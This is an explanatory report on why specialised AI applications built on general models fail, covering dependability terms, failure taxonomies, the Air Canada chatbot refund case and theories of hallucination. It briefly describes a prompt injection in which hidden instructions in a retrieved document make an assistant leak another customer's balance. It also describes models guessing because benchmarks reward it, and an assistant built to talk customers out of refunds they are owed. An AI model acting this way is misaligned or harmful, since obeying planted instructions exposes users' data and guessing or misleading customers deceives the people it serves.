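# Dependability risks of specialised AI applications built on general models

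## Applications built on general models, and the vocabulary of failure

A specialised AI application is a software product with one defined job, such as finding case law, writing up a medical consultation, answering customers' questions or changing computer code. Many run on a general model, which a supplier has trained on broad data and other companies can adapt to many tasks. General models are also called foundation models or general-purpose AI models. The company that sells the application usually did not train the model. It adds instructions, data, tools and an interface, and offers the result as something a law firm or a clinic can rely on.

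That reliance can go wrong in ordinary ways. A research tool cites a judgment that no court gave, or a note-taking tool records a symptom that the patient never mentioned. Engineers and researchers disagree about where to look for the cause. Some look to the model, others to the gap between what builders test and what users ask. Many safety engineers look at how people and organisations control the whole system, and one school of accident theory holds that some systems are complex enough to have accidents however well people run them. All of them need words for the parts of an application and the steps by which it fails, and most of those words come from work on computers that began decades before language models.

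### The parts of an application

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes an imaginary customer-support assistant that is a good example of a specialised application. The assistant reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions, and recommends when a person should take over, but it cannot change the account.

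The general model, here a large language model, is the bottom layer. It takes in text and produces text. The supplier trains it and usually runs it on its own computers, selling access by the call. Each call sends the model a prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a survey of 22 systems, divides the prompt into an instruction, a context (such as the conversation so far) and the task.

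Some builders also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the job. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The builder picks the examples, but the supplier often does the training and keeps the resulting weights.

The builder writes the instructions, also called the system prompt, which set the assistant's role and limits. According to Weber, these instructions distinguish one such component from another, and the model behind them is in principle interchangeable. The same survey notes that small changes of wording can substantially change a prompt's effect. If wording matters that much, instructions tuned on one model may not carry over to another, so models may be less interchangeable in practice.

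In retrieval-augmented generation, the application fetches documents and the model answers from them. In the most common form, software splits the document collection into short passages in advance and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the prompt. The language model is not used in this search and answers from whatever passages it receives. The builder designs the search, while the documents usually belong to the organisation that deploys the product or to an outside publisher.

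Tools let the application take actions as well as write. The model can only output text, so it writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords and the program code, carries it out. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the typical structure as a prompt bound to a set of tools, with a loop that alternates between the model and the tools. An application is an agent if the model's output determines a whole series of such actions. The builder chooses the tools and the permissions, though other companies often run the services behind them. Zhao's assistant has permission only to read, which rules out a good deal of harm.

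Output filters, or guardrails, check text and actions against safety rules or access rights and block or change any that break them. Builders install their own, and suppliers may run others, which the builder often cannot see or switch off.

The builder also designs the interface, which determines when a person can step in. Weber finds that products labelled "copilot" generally ask the user to confirm each step, while those with the newer label "agent" tend to take several steps in a row and show the user only the outcome. Automated workflows can run with nobody watching except at set checkpoints.

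The user decides what to request and how closely to read the answer. The deploying organisation (the phone company, the hospital) decides who uses the product and for which cases, what training users get, and who checks the results. It is sometimes also the builder, but often it buys the product from one.

Of these parts, the builder has least control over the model, on which the application most depends. A builder who rents a model sees its text inputs and outputs but normally cannot examine its weights or training data. The builder also usually cannot stop the supplier from changing the model. Suppliers may offer a fixed, dated version, but they can also withdraw it. Zhao cites measurements by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of the ChatGPT service only months apart. Models with openly published weights are the exception because a builder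 can keep an unchanged copy, though having the weights falls far short of understanding how they work.

Computer engineers met a milder form of this problem long ago with ready-made components. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard reference for the field's terms, warn that such components may contain known and unknown faults, and that their specifications may be incomplete or wrong. A general model is an extreme case because it comes with hardly any specification for any particular job. The same paper defines trust as accepted dependence, and adds that the acceptance can be unthinking, or unwilling where no alternative exists. It gauges trust by how far a system lacks the means to tolerate its supplier's failures. By that measure, a builder who passes the model's text straight to the customer trusts the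 supplier a great deal, regardless of the contract between them.

### Dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give the original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A product that has worked so far does not qualify without evidence that it will keep working. Because every real system sometimes fails, they add a second definition as a test, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and for a support assistant that is more likely to be the phone company than the customer with the wrong bill.

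Dependability is an umbrella over five attributes:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. The assistant responds when a customer opens the chat.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. As a quantity, it is the probability of performing as required, without failure, over a stated period or number of tasks under stated conditions.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
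- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for example to the policy documents.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications, an awkward requirement for an application whose largest part belongs to somebody else.

The attributes can conflict. An assistant that hands every doubtful case to a person becomes safer, and on a busy evening less available.

### From fault to failure

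A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never affect the delivered service.

Suppose someone at the phone company forgets to delete last year's refund policy from the assistant's collection. The leftover file is a fault, but it has no effect until a customer asks about a refund. The search then ranks the old passage as the closest match, which is an error inside the retrieval component. The component fails when it puts that passage into the prompt. This failure is an external fault for the model, and the prompt contains no newer policy, so the model produces a fluent answer with the wrong deadline. A filter that compared deadlines with the current policy could still stop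 the answer, in which case the application would have had an internal error without failing. Without such a filter, the customer reads the wrong deadline and the application has failed. The chain may continue if the customer then sends in the claim too late.

In general, a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the name for an event depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The phone company would say the refund episode was a failure, but the model's supplier could say it was not, since the model answered correctly from the prompt it received. Some disagreements about where failures come from are disagreements about where to draw this boundary.

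Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, meaning what the system is for, rather than its written specification. A service can therefore match its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They accept that this makes some failures subjective and open to dispute. Such disputes are routine for language applications, because nobody can write down in advance every acceptable answer to a billing question.

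The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017) uses these terms differently. Its first meaning for "error" is a human action that produces an incorrect result. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, follows the standard in defining a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. In this usage, a programmer's mistake is the error and the resulting flaw in the code is the fault, so the order is error, fault, failure. The standard also lists "erroneous state of the system" as a meaning of "error", which is close to the older computing usage, so readers can't tell from the word alone which meaning an author intends. From here on, this report uses the order fault, error, failure, which suits general models better because many of their flaws arise in training and can't be traced to one person's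 mistake.

### Reliability, safety and security

People often use these three words as if each guaranteed the others. If an assistant is required to use customers' correct titles and gets every third one wrong, it is unreliable but injures nobody. Zhao makes the general point that frequent harmless errors lower reliability without creating a safety hazard.

The opposite case is a system that does harm while working exactly as specified. In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, one requirement is that the car shall move into the right lane for its next turn. A car with no faults could meet that requirement every time by cutting in front of other drivers. A separate safety requirement is therefore that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. On Khlaaf's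 account, safety work begins from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to harm, and these can arise without any fault.

The first car does seem to have failed in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, because its specification was faulty. But this reasoning doesn't apply when the owner wants the harmful behaviour. If a phone company builds an assistant to talk customers out of refunds they are legally owed, and the assistant does so consistently, it meets its specification and performs its intended function.

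Safety protects the surroundings from the system, whereas security protects the system from hostile surroundings. In the dependability vocabulary, security combines integrity and availability with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the next reply reveals another customer's balance. Even if the assistant had answered ten thousand ordinary questions correctly that day, that record would have been poor evidence of how it would handle the attack.

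### Random and systematic failures

Hardware parts wear out, and the resulting failures are random. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can measure how often relays of that type fail and fit a spare. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they result from a design flaw and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. Khlaaf cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or some similar factor can remove the cause of a systematic failure.

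Systematic failures can look random. Two parts of a program that occasionally write to the same memory at the same moment may cause a crash once a month, with no visible pattern. Failures of general models can look random too, because applications commonly run the models with an element of chance in the choice of each word, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. But training and design determine which wrong answers are likely, and a fresh copy of the model would be wrong just as often. Zhao explains that probabilities are still the right tool, even for software with no element of chance, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures or which inputs users will send.

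Duplicate hardware protects against wear because worn parts fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical copies give no protection against a repeatable design fault, and that the remedy is a second version with a separate design. By the same reasoning, asking the same model a question twice may expose an error caused by random sampling, but it is a weak check for a flaw that training left in the model.

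### Hallucination

The term "hallucination" covers two different defects in plausible model output. The output may be false, or the source it is supposedly based on may not support it. Plausibility is part of the definition because readers spot garbled text at once.

Output can be false about the world, as when the assistant is asked, without any documents, how long customers have to complain to the regulator and gives a period that no rule contains. Output can also be unfaithful to a supplied source, as when the policy document in the prompt allows 30 days and the assistant's summary says 60. Either defect can occur without the other. When the prompt contained last year's policy, the assistant's answer was faithful to it but false, because the deadline had since changed. If the model had ignored that passage and given the new deadline from its training, the answer would have been true even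 though it was unfaithful to the source.

Which defect matters more depends on the task. A clinical note should record what the patient said, even where the patient was mistaken, so faithfulness to the consultation comes first. In legal research both matter, because the cited case has to exist and has to support the point. Retrieval helps with both defects. Weber notes that it reduces fabrication and shows the supporting passages, so users can check the answer. Some of the work of avoiding errors then moves to whoever maintains the documents, and some to the user, who has to open them.

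A hallucination is a failure of the model and a fault in the application, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The application fails when the hallucination reaches the user, and whether that causes a further failure depends on what the user does with it. If a lawyer catches an invented case before filing, the research tool's failure does not become a failure of the law firm's service to its client.

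## How the failures are classified

The terms fault, error and failure are enough to describe a single bad answer, but counting bad answers, comparing products or deciding what to repair first also requires categories. Researchers have sorted failures by whether somebody intended harm, by which part of the application broke and by who suffered, so the same incident can fall into a different category under each scheme. A dispute over a Canadian air fare is a good test of these schemes because several bodies have classified it and nobody outside the airline knows what caused it.

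### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the website's support chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated that the policy did not apply once travel was complete.

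Moffatt also telephoned the airline. An employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

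Air Canada's chatbot failed when it gave a customer the wrong refund rule. If the system is taken to be the whole website, the chatbot's failure was a fault in the site, which then failed by giving out two incompatible rules. The cause of the chatbot's failure is unknown. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the chat took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so there may have been no general model involved. An employee may have typed the answer into a script, perhaps under an older policy. The software may have retrieved an outdated document, or a language model may have made the rule up. The 90-day limit, the named form and the promise of an update fit a stored answer slightly better than an invented one, but language models also produce details like these.

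### Intent and scale

People who write policy need to know whose conduct to regulate, so they tend to start from intent. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief published while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, divide the risks of general models into three groups of three:

- Unreliability covers discrimination and stereotypes, misinformation and privacy violations, and accidents. These arise because nobody can yet ensure that the models behave as intended.
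- Misuse covers cyber crime, biosecurity threats and politically motivated misuse.
- Systemic risks cover the concentration of economic power, the spread of one set of values through widely used models, and change too fast for society to adapt.

Moffatt's case would go under misinformation, a category within unreliability. It would fit almost as well under accidents, which Maham and Küspert describe as unexpected failures during development or deployment. They also argue that applications often inherit risks from the underlying model, so a shortcoming in one model could reach thousands of products. This is a strong reason to regulate model suppliers. But their map has no obvious place for a fault that the deploying company introduces, such as an old policy file, and on the evidence Air Canada's may have been such a fault.

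The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The category therefore covers both a wrong refund rule and scenarios that some experts think could end in human extinction. The report stresses that the two differ and that loss of control would require far more capable systems.

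They define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as intended "by the developer or user". This is looser than the engineering definition, and the "or" is awkward because developers and users can intend different things. For example, an assistant built to talk customers out of refunds functions as its developer intended but not as its users intend.

The report lists five kinds of reliability problem: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, failure in using tools, and failures among several agents working together. Its examples of hallucination include citing "non-existent reduced fare policies for bereaved passengers", which is evidently Moffatt's case. The description is slightly wrong, since the reduced fares existed but passengers had no right to claim them after travelling. More seriously, the example appears in a table of documented problems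 in general-purpose AI, but the tribunal never learned whether the chatbot was a general-purpose AI.

Sorting failures by intent also puts some technical problems in two categories. The report covers prompt injections (attacks through hidden instructions) in a separate box because its reliability section concerns unintended failures. But these attacks work because the model does not dependably separate its user's instructions from other text. A harmless document that happens to contain an instruction could trigger the same behaviour, and the builder would need to make the same repair.

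### Location in the system

A developer with a broken product needs to know which part to examine. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) groups fifteen failure modes by whether they occur in the model itself, the material that goes into the prompt, or the software around the model.

| Reasoning | Input and context | System and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and factual inaccuracy | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts | Wrong calls to tools |
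| Self-contradiction | Prompt injection | Breakdown of an external tool |
| Planning that collapses or loops | Lost or truncated context | Lost communication between agents |
| Overconfidence | Unfamiliar subject matter | Output that breaks business rules |
| Failure to follow the task's constraints | Conflicting instructions | Lower accuracy caused by cost-cutting |

The most useful part of the work by Vinay, a researcher at Microsoft, covers how engineers misdiagnose failures. When a prompt is ambiguous, the model picks one reading without asking for clarification, and engineers often mistake the result for bad reasoning. They blame an unreliable model when instructions conflict, such as "be brief" and "be thorough", or when an outside service has changed its data format. Conversely, when a model calls a function that does not exist, developers can waste time debugging the service that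 was supposed to provide it.

The invented function also shows a weakness in the scheme. Vinay puts it under system and operation, where the problem appears, although the model made up the name much as it might make up a court case. The fifteen modes are sorted partly by where a failure originates and partly by where it becomes visible, and the two criteria can give different answers. Vinay concludes that all fifteen are failures of systems and not of models, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of the first group as errors internal to the model that occur even when the prompt is correct.

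Air Canada's answer would fit at least three of the fifteen categories. It was overconfident because it expressed no doubt, it broke a business rule, and it was a hallucination if a model composed it. If the chatbot had retrieved an old document, however, no input category would fit well. A single out-of-date file is clear, complete and on topic, nobody planted it, and it need not conflict with anything else in the prompt.

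*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) bases its categories on bug reports. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called a server offers the tools, and a host, such as a chat application or a code editor, connects to the server to use them.

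The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 13,555 projects that used the protocol's Python library to build a server. They filtered out projects such as tutorials and unpopular ones, which left 279. These had 9,742 closed issues, of which 8,304 were in English. A language model picked out the bug reports and discarded duplicates, stale reports and bugs that nobody could reproduce, which left 3,282. Clustering software grouped these by topic, and the researchers kept the clusters that concerned the protocol. A keyword search added a few more reports, for a total of 407. Two of the researchers then read them all and devised labels as they went, comparing notes after each batch. They excluded 24 reports whose authenticity or root cause they could not determine, and gave the other 383 a total of 419 labels, since one report can describe several faults.

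Of the labels, 31.74% concerned how servers define, run and connect their tools, 28.64% concerned the connection between server and host, and 27.45% concerned the server's installation and environment. Documentation accounted for 6.92% and ordinary programming mistakes for 5.25%.

Taraghi and colleagues assign each fault to the place where someone introduced it or would mainly repair it. A missing software package can therefore belong to any of the three large categories. It is a server fault if it stops the server from starting, a tool fault if it stops one tool from loading, and a host fault if the host's launch settings caused the problem. This rule helps programmers because it usually shows who has to do the repair.

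Only 17 of the 419 labels concern the language model, and 3 of those concern hallucinated commands or content. These low counts do not show that hallucination is rare in applications that use tools, because the researchers set out to study faults in server code. Users also have less reason to report a model's mistakes to server maintainers, who can do little about a supplier's model. In the same team's survey of 41 practitioners, 53% of those who answered the question had encountered faults involving the language model.

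Moffatt's case does not fit any category in this taxonomy, and its age is only part of the reason. If a present-day assistant fetched last year's fare policy through one of these servers, the server would start, the tool would run, and the text would arrive complete and in the right format. The fault would be in the document, which the taxonomy does not cover. Even if the model had made the policy up, the hallucination label would not apply, because it covers invented commands, file paths, web addresses and other references.

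### Levels of description

Classification schemes disagree partly because they treat different kinds of thing as one. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels: failure events, which are the individual wrong outputs that someone observes; the categories into which researchers sort those events; the underlying modes, which are the real clusters of failure that the categories are supposed to match but that nobody can observe directly; and remedies. The paper calls categories a "noisy proxy" for modes.

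One cited example shows how noisy the proxy can be. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, two error types account for 86.35% of the failures of 14 language models. They are NameError, which means the program used an undefined name, and AssertionError, which here generally means the program ran but gave a wrong answer. AssertionError is an easy category to apply, but it gives almost no information about what went wrong.

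A single remedy can also address several categories of failure. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run its calculations as Python code can remove errors in arithmetic, counting, unit conversion and dates, which a taxonomy might list as four problems. They treat the choice of remedies as a covering problem, in which a builder picks a limited number that together remove as much of the overall failure as possible.

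Their larger claim is that one deployment, with fixed tasks, documents, users and rules, has a fairly short list of recurring failures. They assume that the number of distinct categories found after *T* observed failures is at most *A* + *σ* ln *T*, up to a ceiling set by the deployment. They use a cautious value of 1.85 for *σ*. If the actual number stays close to the limit this gives, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. A builder would then learn the common failures quickly but might never see the rare ones.

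Arbuzov and colleagues call this a postulate. They took *σ* from published taxonomies, which have roughly 8 to 20 categories for ten thousand to three hundred thousand failures. They acknowledge that they lack the proper test, which would count new modes as the sample grows within one deployment. The slow growth in the number of categories may also partly reflect how people write taxonomies, since researchers choose how finely to divide their data and a list of 8 to 20 items is about as long as readers will tolerate.

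In Moffatt's case, the event is documented and there are many categories for classifying it, but the underlying failure mode is unknown. A builder can sometimes choose a remedy without knowing the failure mode. If the chatbot had shown customers only the text of the policy page, they would have read the right rule, whether the wrong one came from a script, a file or a model.

### Harm

Incident registers mostly record what happened to people, so their editors can code a case without knowing how the software worked. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI, lists the Air Canada case as *Incident 639*. Software using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has coded the case as "false or misleading information" in the misinformation domain, which is separate from the taxonomy's domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations.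 The refund rule therefore counts as misinformation in this register and as a malfunction in the International AI Safety Report.

Three further codes give the cause as AI, the timing as after deployment and the intent as unintentional. The cause code conflicts with the decision of the tribunal, which blamed the airline's lack of care and described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website". Press coverage may explain the difference. In one headline attached to the entry, the chatbot invented the policy, and in two others it lied. A program that codes from such reports will tend to repeat their account of the cause.

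The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a second register. Its entry *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) is coded for economic and reputational harm, with consumers as the people affected and customer service as the business function. Here too, software assigned the codes. The reputational harm is presumably to the airline, though the airline is not listed among those affected.

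The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a more careful method. Its framework, described in *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred from harm that may occur. By this framework, Moffatt's loss was a tangible harm that occurred. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, two people code each incident independently, others review their work, and a random selection is checked again. This takes time, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports just over 200 incidents coded under the framework.

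Automation can speed up the coding. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) presents a language-model tool as a proof of concept. The tool has processed the whole database, assigning the MIT categories and a severity rating based on CSET's work. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* displays the results, with severity rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

Codes for harm are useful to a regulator or an insurer, who needs to know how often customers lose money and how much. They are much less useful to a builder, because a badly written script and a model that makes things up get the same code if they cause the same financial loss. Even a perfect count of losses would not show the builder which part of a chatbot to fix.

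### Agreement, overlap and remedies

Counts of categories mean little if two people reading the same report would choose different ones. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If coders agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, they score 0.75.

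Two of the researchers in the study by Taraghi and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.75, a measure of agreement, when they sorted 40 issues into bugs, feature requests, questions and everything else. They reached 0.94, on a related version of the statistic, when they judged which clusters of bugs concerned the protocol. Both figures are respectable, but they measure agreement on preparatory steps. The fault categories have no kappa, because the coders devised the labels as they worked and settled their differences by discussion. Some practitioners in the survey had met every fault type specific to the protocol, which suggests that the types are real. The survey does not show whether coders would apply the categories consistently, because recognising a description is easier than deciding which of 29 descriptions fits a particular bug. A direct test would be to give the finished codebook and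 a fresh set of bug reports to people who did not help write it.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* as a checklist for people who write safety standards. They state that its categories overlap and that they do not intend it as a taxonomy. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because reading a repeated item takes only an extra minute, whereas missing an item could have far worse consequences. In a count of incidents, however, overlap inflates the total or forces coders to choose a category arbitrarily.

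A failure's category also does not determine how much it matters. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, note that hallucination may be very important when a model summarises search results and irrelevant when it helps someone brainstorm a story. They see no obvious way to pick out one published taxonomy as universally correct or useful. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* explains that the AI Incident Database supports several taxonomies at once because reasonable people will have good grounds to classify an incident differently.

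That tolerance makes sense for a public archive, but builders can be more demanding, because a category is most useful to them when it points to a repair. The protocol taxonomy does this best, since it sorts faults partly by where the repair should be made. "Hallucination", the most familiar category, is a poor guide to repair.

### Hallucination as a symptom

"Hallucination" describes what a reader sees, and several different faults can produce it. Suppose a present-day airline assistant, built on a general model, tells a customer that bereavement refunds are available after travel. The cause might be any of these:

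| What went wrong | A repair that fits |
|---|---|
| The prompt contained no policy, and the model filled the gap from its training | Supply the policy, or have the assistant decline to answer |
| The search returned last year's policy | Remove the old file and give someone responsibility for updates |
| The software shortened a long prompt and cut the clause that excludes past travel | Change how the software shortens prompts |
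| The customer asked about "a refund", which could mean either of two schemes | Have the assistant ask which one |
| The policy database was down, and the software carried on without it | Stop and report the breakdown |
| The correct policy was in the prompt, and the model misread it | Try another model, or check answers against the policy |

The customer sees the same sentence in all six cases. To tell the cases apart, an engineer needs a record of the exact prompt the model received. If the prompt contains the wrong rule, the fault lies in the documents or the search. If it contains the right rule, the model is the likely cause, and running the same prompt several times will show whether the mistake is occasional or constant. If it contains no rule, the engineer has to find out why the rule is missing and why the assistant answered anyway.

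A remedy chosen only by symptom may not fix the underlying fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists retrieval from an external database and further training to make models more factual among the measures against hallucination. Retrieval is a good remedy for the first fault in the table, but it does nothing for the last, and the second occurs only in systems that use retrieval. Further training might help with the first and the last, but it would not remove the old policy file that causes the second.

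Air Canada could probably have found the fault by checking what the chatbot had stored or received on the day of the chat. The tribunal could hold the airline liable without identifying the fault, because the wrong rule had appeared on the airline's website, the airline had been careless about the rule's accuracy, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the rule and lost money.

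## The view that the model is the source of failure

The simplest view is that specialised applications fail mainly because the general model produces false statements, such as a refund rule that does not exist. The remedy, on this view, is a model better trained to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", instead of guessing. The view appeals to builders because they have little control over the model. If a supplier trained a model to stop inventing facts, every product that runs on it would improve at once.

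The fullest theoretical case comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. They compare such a model to a student who guesses in a hard exam. They argue that the early stage of training produces falsehoods even if all the training text is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. They do not estimate what share of application failures begin this way, so the view that the model is the source of those failures goes further than their argument.

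### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, developers train a model on a large body of text to predict each word from the words before it. Researchers call the result a base model. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), concerns calibrated base models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the paper's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text, on average, with the same probability. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text.

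No rule separates true statements about who ate what for lunch, where and on which day from false ones, so a model can learn only the true ones it has seen. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many true statements the training text lacks with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the probability that the next example is new is roughly the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. If half of the lunch statements in the training text appear once, about half of those in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half of its probability to lunch statements it has never seen. Nearly all of that half goes to false statements, because the model cannot distinguish them from true ones and they vastly outnumber them.

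With a probability of at least 99%, their simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of facts in the training text, counting repeats, and *M* is the share that appear exactly once. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each document has at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Falsehoods in the training text would only lead to more hallucination. The last assumption is more of a concern, because a model could learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day and hallucinate less about them.

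### From generating to classifying

The earlier result leaves out prompts and gives the model no way to abstain. Kalai and colleagues add both, and derive the result about rare facts from a more general theorem that also covers other kinds of mistakes. They start from the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which ought to be easier than writing a valid one.

Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*. All the training text is valid. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, each equally likely. A language model can sit this test because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as an error. Let *C* be the model's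 error rate on this test, and let *G* be the probability that it generates an error when it writes. Then, for any base model:

*G* ≥ 2*C* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, the test draws that falsehood with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as large. If the model wrongly rejects some valid statements, their share of the training text is twice their share of the test, because valid items make up only half the test. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability about equal to that training share. Each valid statement there has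 probability at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the probability goes to errors.

The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. A model not trained on the date gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each probability is below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. This also makes δ zero, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

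For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues combine the theorem with Turing's estimate. They define the singleton rate, *s*, as the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%:

*G* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). They offer the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower the guaranteed figure. With perfect calibration it is about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. They also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly *s*, so rare facts alone do not force it any higher.

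This bound doesn't explain invented citations, probably the best-known failure of legal research tools. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting invented cases, but they find no statistical reason for a model to make up references to articles and books, which usually appear many times in training text. Many published judgments also appear repeatedly, because later judgments and commentaries cite them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the 2025 work, suggest that a poor model may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

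Poor models also explain some mistakes in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word and counts correctly. These mistakes come from the model itself, which supports the view that the model is the source of failure, but there is no proof that a better model must make them.

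### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training removes many of a base model's falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

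The grading affects models because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and which version to release. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

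The proposed remedy is to print the price of a mistake next to the question. Each question has a confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

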